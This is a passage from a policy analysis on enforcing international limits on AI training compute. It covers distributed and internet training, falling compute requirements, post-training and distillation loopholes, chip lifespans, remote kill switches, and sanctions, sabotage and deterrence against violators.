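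A government can collect much of this information on its own, but its rivals may not believe what it reports, especially if its agencies refuse to show how they got the information. The United States did not publish its evidence on Al Kibar until April 2008, seven months after the bombing, and international inspectors took until 2011 to conclude that the building had very likely been a reactor.

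## Training on scattered machines or with less computing power

Searching for hidden data centres works only if a forbidden training run needs one, and two developments could remove that need. In distributed training, a developer spreads one run over several sites, none of which has to be large. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a run that takes hundreds of chips today may take a handful in a few years.

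Distributed training makes sites harder to spot but doesn't reduce the number of chips needed, so an authority that tracks chips well could still catch it. The falling need for computation is the bigger problem, because it means a violator needs to buy and hide fewer chips. If progress continues at its estimated past rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 10²² in a little over four years, and sixteen H100s could then produce it in 18 days.

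### Why chips have to exchange updates

Training a large model takes hundreds of thousands of small adjustments to its weights. For each one, the chips divide a batch of data between them, and each chip works out how the weights should change to fit its share. The result, called a gradient, has one number for every weight. The chips then average their gradients, make the same change to their copies of the weights and start on the next batch. Without this exchange, they would soon be training different models. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips update each other several times a second.

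Very fast cables let machines inside a data centre exchange updates quickly enough to train a model together, but an ordinary internet connection is far too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses DeepSeek's V3 as an example, a model with 671 billion weights that took about 235,000 updates to train. A home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second would need eight days for each exchange, or about 5,000 years for the whole run.

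In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published a way around this called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model on many batches without contacting the others. The sites then share only the total change to their copies since the last exchange, average those changes and continue from the same updated model. With 500 batches between exchanges, traffic falls 500-fold, and the researchers found only a small loss in performance.

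Sites can also send less data in each exchange. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model of 72 billion weights over the internet. Each contributor sent only the 64 largest numbers from every block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each rounded value and 12 for its position. The rest stayed on the contributor's machine and counted towards later exchanges. This reduced each upload 146-fold, from 288 gigabytes to about 2, and the contributors exchanged updates only once every 30 batches. In theory, smaller and less frequent uploads would together cut the 5,000 years in the DeepSeek example to a little over one.

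The drawback is a somewhat worse model for the same computation, because the copies diverge while the sites work separately and averaging them cancels some of what each has learned. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as reducing the computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as many FLOP as a single data centre to get the same result. This is an extrapolation, since nobody seems to have tried a training run with anything like 10,000 sites.

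### A few linked sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that connect several of their own data centres from volunteers who pool computers over the internet. This distinction matters for enforcement because a company's sites have one owner and usually many chips.

Companies already train models across more than one site. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights on about 3,000 chips at two sites 1,000 kilometres apart, and kept over 96% of the speed it had reached in one data centre.

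Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much bigger version, with 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. Together they would draw 10,000 megawatts and could complete a training run of 5×10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days. They would exchange gradients after every batch, roughly every five seconds, through 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. Epoch AI estimates the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would lengthen the run by at most five days.

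This arrangement would help a company find enough electricity, but it wouldn't hide the training. Each site would draw at least 300 megawatts, making it easy for satellites to find, and laying the fibre would mean digging up thousands of kilometres of roadside.

Smaller sites with ordinary connections are more worrying for an inspector. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google trained a model of 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can usually provide. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for conventional training. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1%, against 64.4% for conventional training. The method can also use chips of different generations in the same run and continue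 training if a whole site fails, both of which would suit someone who had collected a mixture of smuggled chips.

A state that wanted to complete a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP in three months would need 160,000 H100s. If it put 7,000 in each building, just below the size that satellites can reliably pick out, it would need 23 buildings. At the rate of loss that Epoch AI reports, the model would be about as good as one trained in a single data centre with a little over half the computation. The state would have broken the limit without building anything conspicuous, but it would have to accept a weaker model or a longer run.

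The same method weakens the MIRI draft's 16-chip rule, because a violator could combine twenty clusters of sixteen H100s, all in separate places, for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft counts linked machines as one cluster if their connection exceeds 25 gigabits a second, and Google's links carried at most a fifth of that. The draft also covers machines that their owner has networked to share a task, but an inspector could apply that rule only after learning what the machines were doing.

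A violator with 23 small sites still has to get 160,000 chips. To make up for the loss in quality within the same three months, it would need about twice as many chips and more buildings to hold them. More sites also mean more leases, more electricity contracts and more staff who might talk. Distributed training therefore makes satellite pictures much less useful at the highest limits, where they had helped most, but sales records and factory accounts remain almost as useful.

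### Training over the internet

Volunteers and small companies have trained several models over the public internet. The size of a run is roughly six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training text:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

The table compares four training runs with the one that produced Grok 4, an xAI model from 2025. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, making it the largest run Epoch knew of at the time.

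| Run | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Share of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10²² | 0.01% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3×10²³ | 0.06% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5×10²³ | 0.1% |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7×10²⁰ | 0.0001% |

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest training run on scattered machines so far, measured by computation. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* also puts the record at 0.1% of frontier scale. The true share may be lower, because the leading companies' newest models have probably used more computation than Grok 4.

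Orion-100B has more weights, but Cruz describes it in *Orion-100B* as a two-day trial of the system rather than an attempt to make a useful model. The trial ran on 48 chips in five American data centres, at about 65% of the speed the same chips would have reached side by side.

Covenant-72B did produce a useful model, though a dated one. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. It did worse than Meta's model on several other tests. *ImportAI 449* (2026) says people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024.

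Anyone with suitable hardware could join the run. Import AI puts the number of contributors at about 20, each with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, while 0G, a rival company, counts more than 70. Both figures may be right, since contributors could join and leave during the run. Software scored each contribution by how much it improved the model, which kept out people who sent copied or useless updates. The run used a blockchain (a shared public ledger) to coordinate the work and reward contributors.

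This openness could have helped a government enforce a ban. The contributors exchanged updates through one company's cloud storage, and every participant could see where the files were. Officials could have joined the run and identified many of the other participants, or ordered the storage company to stop hosting the files. People who wanted to train secretly would need a closed group, and would find fewer helpers.

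However, 0.1% of frontier scale is large compared with the lower limits. Covenant-72B used half the maximum computation that the MIRI draft would allow, and nearly fifty times the threshold above which a developer would need approval. Each contributor's eight B200s have the peak speed of about 18 H100s, which would have put them barely over the 16-chip limit.

Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued from late 2025, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doesn't expect this before 2030. It thinks engineers can solve the bandwidth problem, but doubts that small projects can gather enough chips.

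Epoch AI uses two existing projects to estimate how large a training run over the internet could be. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, is the largest volunteer computing project ever. A network that matched its peak speed for 100 days could complete a run of 2×10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold in the American bill. The equipment that runs Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, and the same sum spent on AI chips would support a run of about 3×10²⁷ FLOP. But Bitcoin miners get paid and simulating proteins is legal, so neither project shows how many people would join a forbidden run. Epoch AI concludes that, because models can be trained over the internet, regulators cannot control models below a certain size by watching large data centres.

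### Phones, laptops and gaming computers

If every device could take part in training, a limit would be very hard to enforce without controlling ordinary electronics. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that one frontier training run would need about 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the Chinese government could perhaps organise an effort that large, but not secretly.

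These devices would contribute much less to training than their number suggests. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, AI chips do AI work at tens to thousands of times the speed of an ordinary computer's processor. The devices also have too little memory. A typical laptop has 16 gigabytes, while training a model of 72 billion weights by the usual method takes more than a terabyte, because the chips store several numbers for every weight. The owner would have to split the model between many devices and send intermediate results from one to the next throughout the run.

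Orion-100B and a run by the company Pluralis show that such splitting is possible. For Orion-100B, Cruz shrank the intermediate results from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. However, that trial used data-centre chips, and their connections could upload about 14 times as fast as the home connection in Epoch AI's example. By contrast, Pluralis trained a model of 7.5 billion weights on more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics chips around the world. Covenant-72B is about ten times as large, but its 20 contributors used about a tenth as many chips.

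The estimate of 5 to 10% depends on the size of the run. If it refers to a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the same efficiency would need 1/500 as many devices, or 0.01 to 0.02% of the world total. That would still be around a million devices, and their owners would probably notice flat batteries and slow connections.

Gaming computers are a bigger gap in a ban than phones. The best gaming cards are probably more than a tenth as fast as an H100, and Nvidia sells desktop cards for AI work that come even closer to its speed. The model treaty leaves it to a technical body to decide which of these cards count as AI chips. A regulator could reasonably include the desktop AI cards, but including every powerful gaming card would bring millions of households under the treaty.

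Growth in consumer electronics could also make a ban harder to enforce. At current rates, the total computing power of new consumer devices would double by the mid-2030s, but an economic boom driven by AI could make that happen sooner. Plan A would respond to a doubling by setting tradable production quotas or by having manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* notes that Nvidia has already limited the AI performance of some consumer graphics chips. It warns that this trend could reverse, particularly if consumer graphics chips become the only chips that Nvidia and its competitors can sell to China.

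Companies are under commercial pressure to put more AI on personal devices. According to Tom's Hardware's *Apple researchers turn idle Macs into a virtual GPU cloud with ‘Minions’*, Apple's researchers think a scheme for pooling idle Macs could support model training. A redesign of such devices to block training would have to leave them able to run AI models, which uses much the same arithmetic as training.

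### The same ability from less computation

Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Some change the model's design, for example by activating only part of it for each word. Others improve the training data or use the chip's memory more efficiently.

Scher and colleagues cite the best-known estimate of the rate, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by Anson Ho and colleagues. Ho's team collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predicted the next word in two standard collections of text. They then used a statistical model to separate the effect of a language model's size and training data from the effect of the year it was built. They estimated that the computation needed for a given score halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year, with a wide 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving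 time.

If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, it falls a hundredfold in 4.4 years. The sixteen chips that the MIRI draft lets anyone keep would now need five years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. After four years of threefold annual progress, they could match that run's result in about three weeks. With a year's work, they could match DeepSeek's R1 after less than three years of such progress, and Grok 4 after about seven.

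In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues dispute how widely such a rate applies. They tested the main improvements from 2012 to 2023 on small models and used published estimates for the rest. Together, these improvements explained less than a hundredfold efficiency gain, far below the roughly 22,000-fold gain implied by earlier work. Most of the difference came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so progress has been much slower for small models than at the frontier.

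| Time for the computation needed to halve | Until 10²⁴ FLOP becomes 10²² | Until 5×10²⁶ FLOP becomes 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months (fast end of Ho and colleagues' range) | 2.8 years | 3.7 years |
| 8 months (their central estimate) | 4.4 years | 6 years |
| 14 months (slow end) | 7.7 years | 10.5 years |
| 20 months (Gundlach and colleagues' limit for small models) | 11 years | 15 years |

A violator who has to stay small is probably closer to the slower rows of the table. But neither study covers post-training well, and much recent progress has come from it. Astral Codex Ten says the price of using AI falls much faster, about 40-fold a year. That price also reflects cheaper chips, smaller models and competition, so it doesn't measure how quickly training needs fall.

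It is also unclear whether past rates of improvement would continue under a ban. Researchers found many of the improvements by running experiments on large numbers of chips, and a ban would close the laboratories that do this. But it might also push the remaining researchers to work on efficiency, because they could no longer use more chips. Existing models, which the MIRI draft would leave in service, could help them.

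The 320 H100s needed for a three-month run of 10²⁴ FLOP now cost about $10 million. If the computing needed for the same result halved every eight months, the chips required after 4.4 years would cost about $100,000 at today's prices. If the price of computing also kept falling by 30% a year, as Astral Codex Ten says it has, they would cost around $20,000. A ban that restricted chip sales would probably slow or reverse the fall in prices, but it would not affect the fall in the amount of computing needed.

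### What a training limit leaves out

A limit on training FLOP works best when a developer trains a model from scratch in one long run and then needs little computing power to use it, but developers increasingly improve models in other ways.

Reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model learns from its own scored attempts at problems, suits scattered machines because those writing the attempts only have to download a recent copy of the model and send back text. Epoch AI explains that the copy can be two to five updates old, so the machines don't have to wait for each new one. In its INTELLECT-2 run, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines or groups of machines to train an existing model with 32 billion weights. The machines that wrote the attempts used four times as much computing power as those that adjusted the weights, so a limit that counted only the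 adjustments would have missed 80% of the computation. Reinforcement learning seriously weakens a limit if the rules are loosely written, but less so if they count everything a developer does to produce the new weights.

A developer can also use more computation each time the model runs, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times and choose the best answer. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, Epoch AI, 2023) estimated that a developer could cut training computation about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much computation on each answer. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could then do some of the work of one trained with 10²⁵. This would be too expensive for a popular chatbot, but a government might pay for it to answer a few important questions, such as how to train a better model. Training thresholds don't count this computation, and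 a data centre's operator could run it while truthfully reporting that no model had been trained there.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, takes even less computing power. In 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written with the help of its R1 model, to improve several smaller models, one of which had 32 billion weights. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 8×10²⁰ FLOP for that model. Even three passes would stay well below 10²² FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval. However, distillation spreads existing abilities, and the trained model rarely becomes much better than the one it learns from. It therefore undermines a limit meant to keep dangerous skills away from criminals more than one meant to stop anybody from building a superintelligence.

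Anyone can download an open-weight model, keep it and build on its existing training. Adding 10²² FLOP of training to a model that took 10²⁵ produces something far more capable than 10²² FLOP could from scratch. In 2026 Astral Codex Ten predicted that, if trends held, open-weight models would match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, then among the strongest closed models, within 6 to 12 months. If so, a government that introduced a ban could not recall models about a year or less behind the frontier, because they would already be on computers around the world. The MIRI draft limits post-training partly for this reason, but its 16-chip rule is too loose to enforce that limit.

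Plan A would stop companies from releasing new open-weight models after 2030. Astral Codex Ten calls this a real loss of freedom, though the ban would not involve searching anyone's computer. It also suggests the practice may end anyway, because training a leading open model already costs over $100 million and few companies will give away one that cost $10 billion.

### Lower limits

The simplest response to falling compute needs is to lower the limit, and the MIRI draft allows its members to change the thresholds. To keep up with a threefold yearly fall, they would have to cut the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP after about four years, and the level at which developers need approval from 10²² to 10²⁰. A single H100 passes 10²⁰ FLOP in three days, and a good gaming computer might do so in a month.

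The limit on unmonitored chips would also shrink, from sixteen H100s to one after two and a half years. Inspectors would then have to account for individual chips in universities, hospitals and small companies, and many of the runs they stopped would be harmless. Sastry and colleagues wanted to leave this kind of small-scale computing alone. Lowering the threshold also can't recover chips that people have already bought legally and taken home.

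### Limits on use

An authority could restrict inference by capping each customer's computing power or by allowing chips to run only approved models. *If Anyone Builds It* favours using existing chips only for low-capability AI, not for new research, and says this would be hard but not impossible to check. Such a rule could cover both heavy computation when a model is used and the large-scale generation of examples for distillation.

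It would also restrict the activities the MIRI draft is meant to preserve. A drug company that asks a model to examine a million molecules may use as much computing power as a team looking for better training methods. To tell them apart, a person or a trusted machine would have to read customers' requests, and few companies would welcome either. Customers could also divide their work between accounts.

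Inference limits have little effect outside monitored data centres, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. The weights of Covenant-72B occupy about 144 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so two H100s have just enough memory to hold them. An authority that can't find clusters of twenty chips is very unlikely to find pairs.

### Limits on research

MIRI proposes slowing the improvement of training methods. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban research that brings superintelligence closer and research that makes the agreement harder to verify. The second ban would presumably cover work on better distributed training. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find violations, since this research needs no special building.

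Scher and colleagues note that models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP will be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time any agreement takes effect. After that, each further improvement would let a smaller group of chips do what once took a data centre. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that governments can find every important site for as long as a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips. If the number of chips needed falls threefold each year, 100,000 becomes about 1,200 after four years and 140 after six. Satellites could not pick out a site of either size, and sales records would have to be almost perfect to trace the chips. On this reasoning, a limit on chips alone would work for only a few years, while MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades.

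An imperfect research ban could still make a difference. If it cut the pace of improvement to a quarter, a hundredfold fall in the computing power needed for training would take almost 18 years instead of 4.4. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that such a slowdown is achievable because few people have the necessary skills, probably hundreds or a few thousand at the top companies. Most of them would not want to break the law, and those who broke it would lose their funding and their colleagues' help. Governments could require a licence to publish certain results, as they do for some exports. They could also pay researchers to work on something else, as the United States paid former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

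If Anyone Builds It also gives reasons for doubt. By a looser definition, tens of millions of software engineers might be able to contribute. Some prominent researchers have said they would accept the destruction of humanity for the sake of progress, and a law might not deter them. A government that saw superintelligence as a strategic asset could employ its own scientists in secret.

It would also be hard to define what the ban covers. A method that reduces the computing power needed to train large AI models often does the same for translation software and medical imaging. Researchers can test many ideas on a few chips, well within the legal limits, and a successful idea may take only a few lines of code to describe. Requiring licences for publications would face legal resistance in the United States, where a federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer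 source code. Enforcement would depend on monitoring what scientists write and say, and many people who accept inspections of data centres would reject that.

*Plan A* takes nearly the opposite approach and would make all AI research public. Planned Obsolescence supports this because regulators could learn from open research which methods are dangerous while there is still time to stop using them. Astral Codex Ten adds that publishing methods would let many companies catch up, and reports a forecast that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. It also warns that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban on open-weight models but drop the requirement to publish.

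A secret project could use the published methods too, but under Plan A it would face legal rivals with far more chips. Under the MIRI draft it would have no legal rivals, so research restrictions matter much more for a complete halt than for a plan that lets AI advance slowly under supervision.

Neither plan would work well if a sudden discovery made superintelligence possible on a few hundred chips. One participant in the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* asked how the plan accounted for a secret team developing a brain-like design. The reply was that large leaps that work far below frontier scale have been rare, and that nothing in Plan A would obviously make them more common. That record is a reasonable guide for the next few years, but a weaker one for a halt of several decades. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that governments may eventually become unable to prevent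 superintelligence, and argues that each month of delay makes the task harder.

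## What governments can do once they find a violation, and what policing costs

Discovery deters a violator only if they also expect to be punished, or expect someone to stop the training run before it finishes. Governments can punish or stop companies on their own soil, but they have much less power over other states. A state that already owns enough chips can keep using them for years after its suppliers stop selling to it, and sanctions also work slowly. Sabotage and bombing are realistic mainly against countries that can't hit back hard. The United States and China together could put great pressure on almost any other country, but neither could safely force the other to stop.

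### Prosecuting companies

Police can enter a company's data centre and turn off the electricity the same day they find a violation. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a training run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP takes five months, so they would have time to stop it. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes only seven hours and would probably finish before they arrived, so the government has to deter the company's staff from starting it.

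Criminal trials are too slow to stop a violation in progress. In the Super Micro case, the first guilty plea came about a year and a half after the shipments. The prospect of a trial can still deter executives who expect to stay in the country. The Sanders bill's prison sentences of up to 20 years would probably deter them more than fines, because a company that hoped to own the first superintelligence could treat a fine as a business expense. Prosecution is useless when a government has ordered the training.

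### Cutting off chips

The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could stop their companies from selling chips, memory or chipmaking machines to a violator. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* proposes export controls on any country that builds data centres above an agreed size. Leahy and Alfour wrote it for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

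If a violator rents its chips, the cloud company could stop even a run of a few days by closing the account. The threat of losing access is therefore credible against companies and small states that have no large data centres of their own. A violator that owns its chips loses only future deliveries. That is a serious commercial punishment while the industry is growing so fast. If the world's stock of chips grew 2.3-fold in a year, a company that began with 10% of it and bought nothing would end with about 4%. But a training threshold is a fixed number of FLOP, so the company could exceed it with its old chips as easily as before.

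Ending maintenance has a similar delay. If ASML's engineers stopped servicing machines in China, Chinese fabs would make fewer chips in later years, but the chips already in data centres would keep running.

### How long AI chips last

Cutting off the supply of new AI chips would work quickly if existing chips wore out quickly. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts their useful life at one to three years, based partly on an unnamed Google architect's remark that heavily used chips survive three years at most. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces that remark to an anonymous investor's social media post. The remark seems to come from a paid interview arranged by a firm that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer questions. The architect gave an estimate without citing failure records.

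TrendForce describes a better-supported estimate, based on Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the training 220 times. That rate would produce about 1,490 faults a year, which suggests that 9% of the chips fail each year and 27% in three years. The true loss may be lower, because engineers can sometimes return a faulty chip to service.

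A three-year maximum looks wrong, because older machines lasted longer. Goedecke cites a study of Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled section, more than 95% of the graphics chips survived three years. After six years, more than 90% were still working in the coolest positions and more than 60% in the warmest. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Newer chips run hotter, however, and may fail sooner.

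Cloud companies replace working chips because new ones do far more with the same electricity (Fortune, 2026). By Goedecke's figures, Nvidia's B100 does five times the work of an A100 for twice the power. A violator who couldn't buy B100s would keep using A100s and pay for two and a half times as much electricity to do the same work.

The table shows what a 9% yearly loss would do to a state that owned 500,000 H100s when its suppliers stopped selling:

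| Years after the cut-off | H100s still working | Time to reach 5×10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 4 weeks |
| 3 | 377,000 | 5½ weeks |
| 5 | 312,000 | 6½ weeks |
| 10 | 195,000 | 10½ weeks |

Failures would probably become more frequent as the chips aged, so the last row may be too generous. Even if every chip failed after five years, as one critic of Plan A suggests most would, the state would have had time for dozens of runs. A cut-off could still obstruct a secret project that needed a decade of research to reach superintelligence, but it can't prevent a single forbidden run.

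### Switching chips off from a distance

Under Plan A, AI chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt them at any time, according to Astral Codex Ten. Until that software is ready, the chips could have cruder kill switches.

A chip that waits for an order to stop is easy to protect, because its owner can disconnect it from the network. A stronger design would make the chip stop unless it regularly received a new permit signed by both governments. The length of the permit then limits what a violator can do after the other side refuses to renew it. With 100,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed, the limits would be:

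- one hour: 1.4×10²³ FLOP
- one day: 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP
- one week: 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP

Permits that expired every hour would stop a site of this size before it reached any of the proposed ceilings. With daily permits, the site could pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP before its permit expired, and with weekly permits it could also pass the American bill's limit of 10²⁵. No other response is fast enough to stop a government that expels the inspectors from a declared data centre and starts training that afternoon.

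Chips already in use have no such switch, and a state that physically holds a chip may be able to defeat one. Governments would also hesitate to let a rival switch off the computers that run their banks, hospitals and armies. Suspicion is already high. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that there were any. A state that planned to cheat could also make some chips without the switch in its own factories.

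### Sanctions, sabotage and force

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the MIRI draft, describes escalating "protective actions" against anyone who moves towards superintelligence. These begin with sanctions, continue with cyberattacks, and end with seizing or disabling the hardware or, in extreme cases, destroying it. The team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat a country that pursues a forbidden technology.

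North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and has kept its weapons despite severe sanctions from most of the world. Iran accepted limits on enrichment in 2015, but only after years of economic pressure. Sanctions could punish a state that had broken a limit on AI training and might discourage others, but they would take effect long after a three-month training run had ended.

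Sabotage can be faster. Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz around 2010, though Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. A large data centre would probably be easier to disable once an attacker had located it, since its power and cooling equipment stands outdoors.

An air force can destroy a building within hours of receiving the order, but governments may take months to give it, as Israel did before it bombed the Syrian reactor at Al Kibar. Syria never rebuilt the reactor. But after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret enrichment programme in about 1982. Bombing a data centre might likewise lead the owner to hide the next one better, and would achieve little if somebody had already copied the model elsewhere.

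Neither Syria nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. A threat to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be hard to believe if the only offence were a training run slightly over the limit.

### Countries outside an agreement

If some countries refused to join, the MIRI team argues, a coalition led by the United States and China could contain them by controlling chips, fabs and cloud access. Outsiders could not buy AI chips or the machines to make them, and their existing chips would gradually fail. They could not rent computing power from the coalition either, because inspectors would check what the coalition's chips were doing. Coalition members would also bar their own citizens from funding, teaching or otherwise helping a forbidden project anywhere.

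To encourage countries to join, the coalition would also let members use its computing clusters for permitted work, and richer countries would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Countries that stayed out would face trade restrictions, including import bans on their AI services. Without such bans, companies in those countries could undercut competitors that had to pay for compliance.

The team acknowledges that containment might not be complete. A few leading researchers could move abroad, or a member could secretly carry out research in a country that had not signed. Outsiders could also find methods that need less computing power, though the team thinks a country with few chips would need many years to erase the coalition's advantage that way.

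Containment works better when the threshold is higher. An outsider would need 160,000 H100s to complete a training run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP in three months, and would find it very hard to get that many without a major supplier. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time would need only 320, fewer than smugglers have delivered in a single order. A country that started with 1,000 H100s and lost 9% of them each year would still have about 390 after a decade, enough for the smaller run.

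Containment also depends on both China and the United States taking part. China makes its own AI chips, and US companies design most of the rest. If either country stayed out, the other could restrict trade, but it couldn't cut off its rival's computing power in time or safely attack its rival's data centres. The MIRI draft would require a country that withdraws to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters. A great power that withdrew to race ahead on AI would have no reason to comply, and might need only days to exceed a training limit.

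Leahy and Alfour suggest agreements that take effect only when enough countries have joined, so that no country has to stop first. They oppose an American ban on new data centres for the same reason, calling it unilateral disarmament. Such a condition could help governments enter an agreement, but would not keep them in it.

### Mutual threats

If neither great power can coerce the other, each might still deter the other by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, first through covert cyberattacks and, if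 those fail, perhaps by striking the data centres. Because each state expects this, none tries. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage and that the great powers are already in this position. It advises governments to make the steps of escalation clear and to build data centres far from cities.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has a weakness. A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, but a state that wants to prevent a superintelligence has to act before one exists, so it must know how far its rival has got. Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that this is the proposal's main problem, because intelligence agencies that watch computing power may miss an advance in methods. David Abecassis of MIRI objected that the proposal sets no clear threshold for action, and that a threshold close to superintelligence might leave no time to respond.

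A vague line may still make leaders cautious, since they can't be sure how much their rival will tolerate. It may also lead a nervous government to attack a project that was years from success. Distributed training makes a limited strike harder, because an attacker would have to disable many buildings to stop a run spread over 23 of them, at much greater risk of war.

Threats of this kind would do little to enforce a fixed limit, because no government would risk a nuclear war over a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. They are more believable against a project that seems close to superintelligence. They could also support inspections, because a government that feared an attack on its data centres would have a reason to let its rival see that they were harmless.

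### Paperwork or surveillance?

In July 2026 Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, compared Plan A's chip rules with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies that handle these drugs have to register, admit inspectors and show that they are secure. A month's supply of Xanax still costs $14, and most people who don't make or sell it never notice the rules. Alexander argues that chips should be easier to regulate because they come from fewer factories with bigger owners. He expects chip prices to rise by perhaps a few percent, and the chip industry to go from being about as regulated as the typical American industry to being among the most heavily regulated 5%.

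Money is unlikely to be the main difficulty. If the 5.9 million chips that Nvidia was expected to sell in 2026 cost $40,000 each, a 1% levy would raise about $2.4 billion. That is more than seven times what the White House requested for BIS, the agency that polices chip exports.

The comparison with medicines raises a privacy concern. Pharmacies record each patient's purchase in a database that every doctor in the state can search, and Alexander admits that the rules cause doctors and patients a lot of aggravation. The equivalent for AI would be a record of everyone who uses a model. Plan A wouldn't require such a record. Its registration rules don't extend beyond data centres, and it would forbid companies to keep consumers' conversations.

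Alexander also points out that the Trump administration introduced similar customer checks and laboratory tests in January 2026 without any outcry about dictatorship. Those rules, which cover chips going to China, show that such checks are workable, but Plan A would also cover American buyers.

Some critics fear that governments would eventually register home computers. Whether they are right depends on the threshold and how long the limit lasts. The table assumes that a training run lasts three months, that the computing needed for a given result falls threefold each year, and that a gaming computer has a tenth of an H100's speed.

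| Limit (FLOP) | H100s needed now | Who would be under the rules at first | Until 16 H100s are enough | Until one gaming computer is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | Universities and small companies as well as data centres | 3 years | 7 years |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | Cloud companies and large research centres | 5 years | 9 years |
| 5×10²⁶ | 160,000 | The largest companies and some governments | 8 years | 13 years |

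Alexander's comparison fits the last row of the table well for most of a decade, but it fits the first row badly from the start because the MIRI draft's 16-chip rule would reach university departments. The critics are wrong about what any of these limits would require on the first day, but they have a point about a low limit that lasts for decades. Scher and colleagues share that worry. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say it would be wrong to try, which is one reason they propose restricting research. If progress slowed to a quarter of its current rate, the periods in the table would be four times as long.

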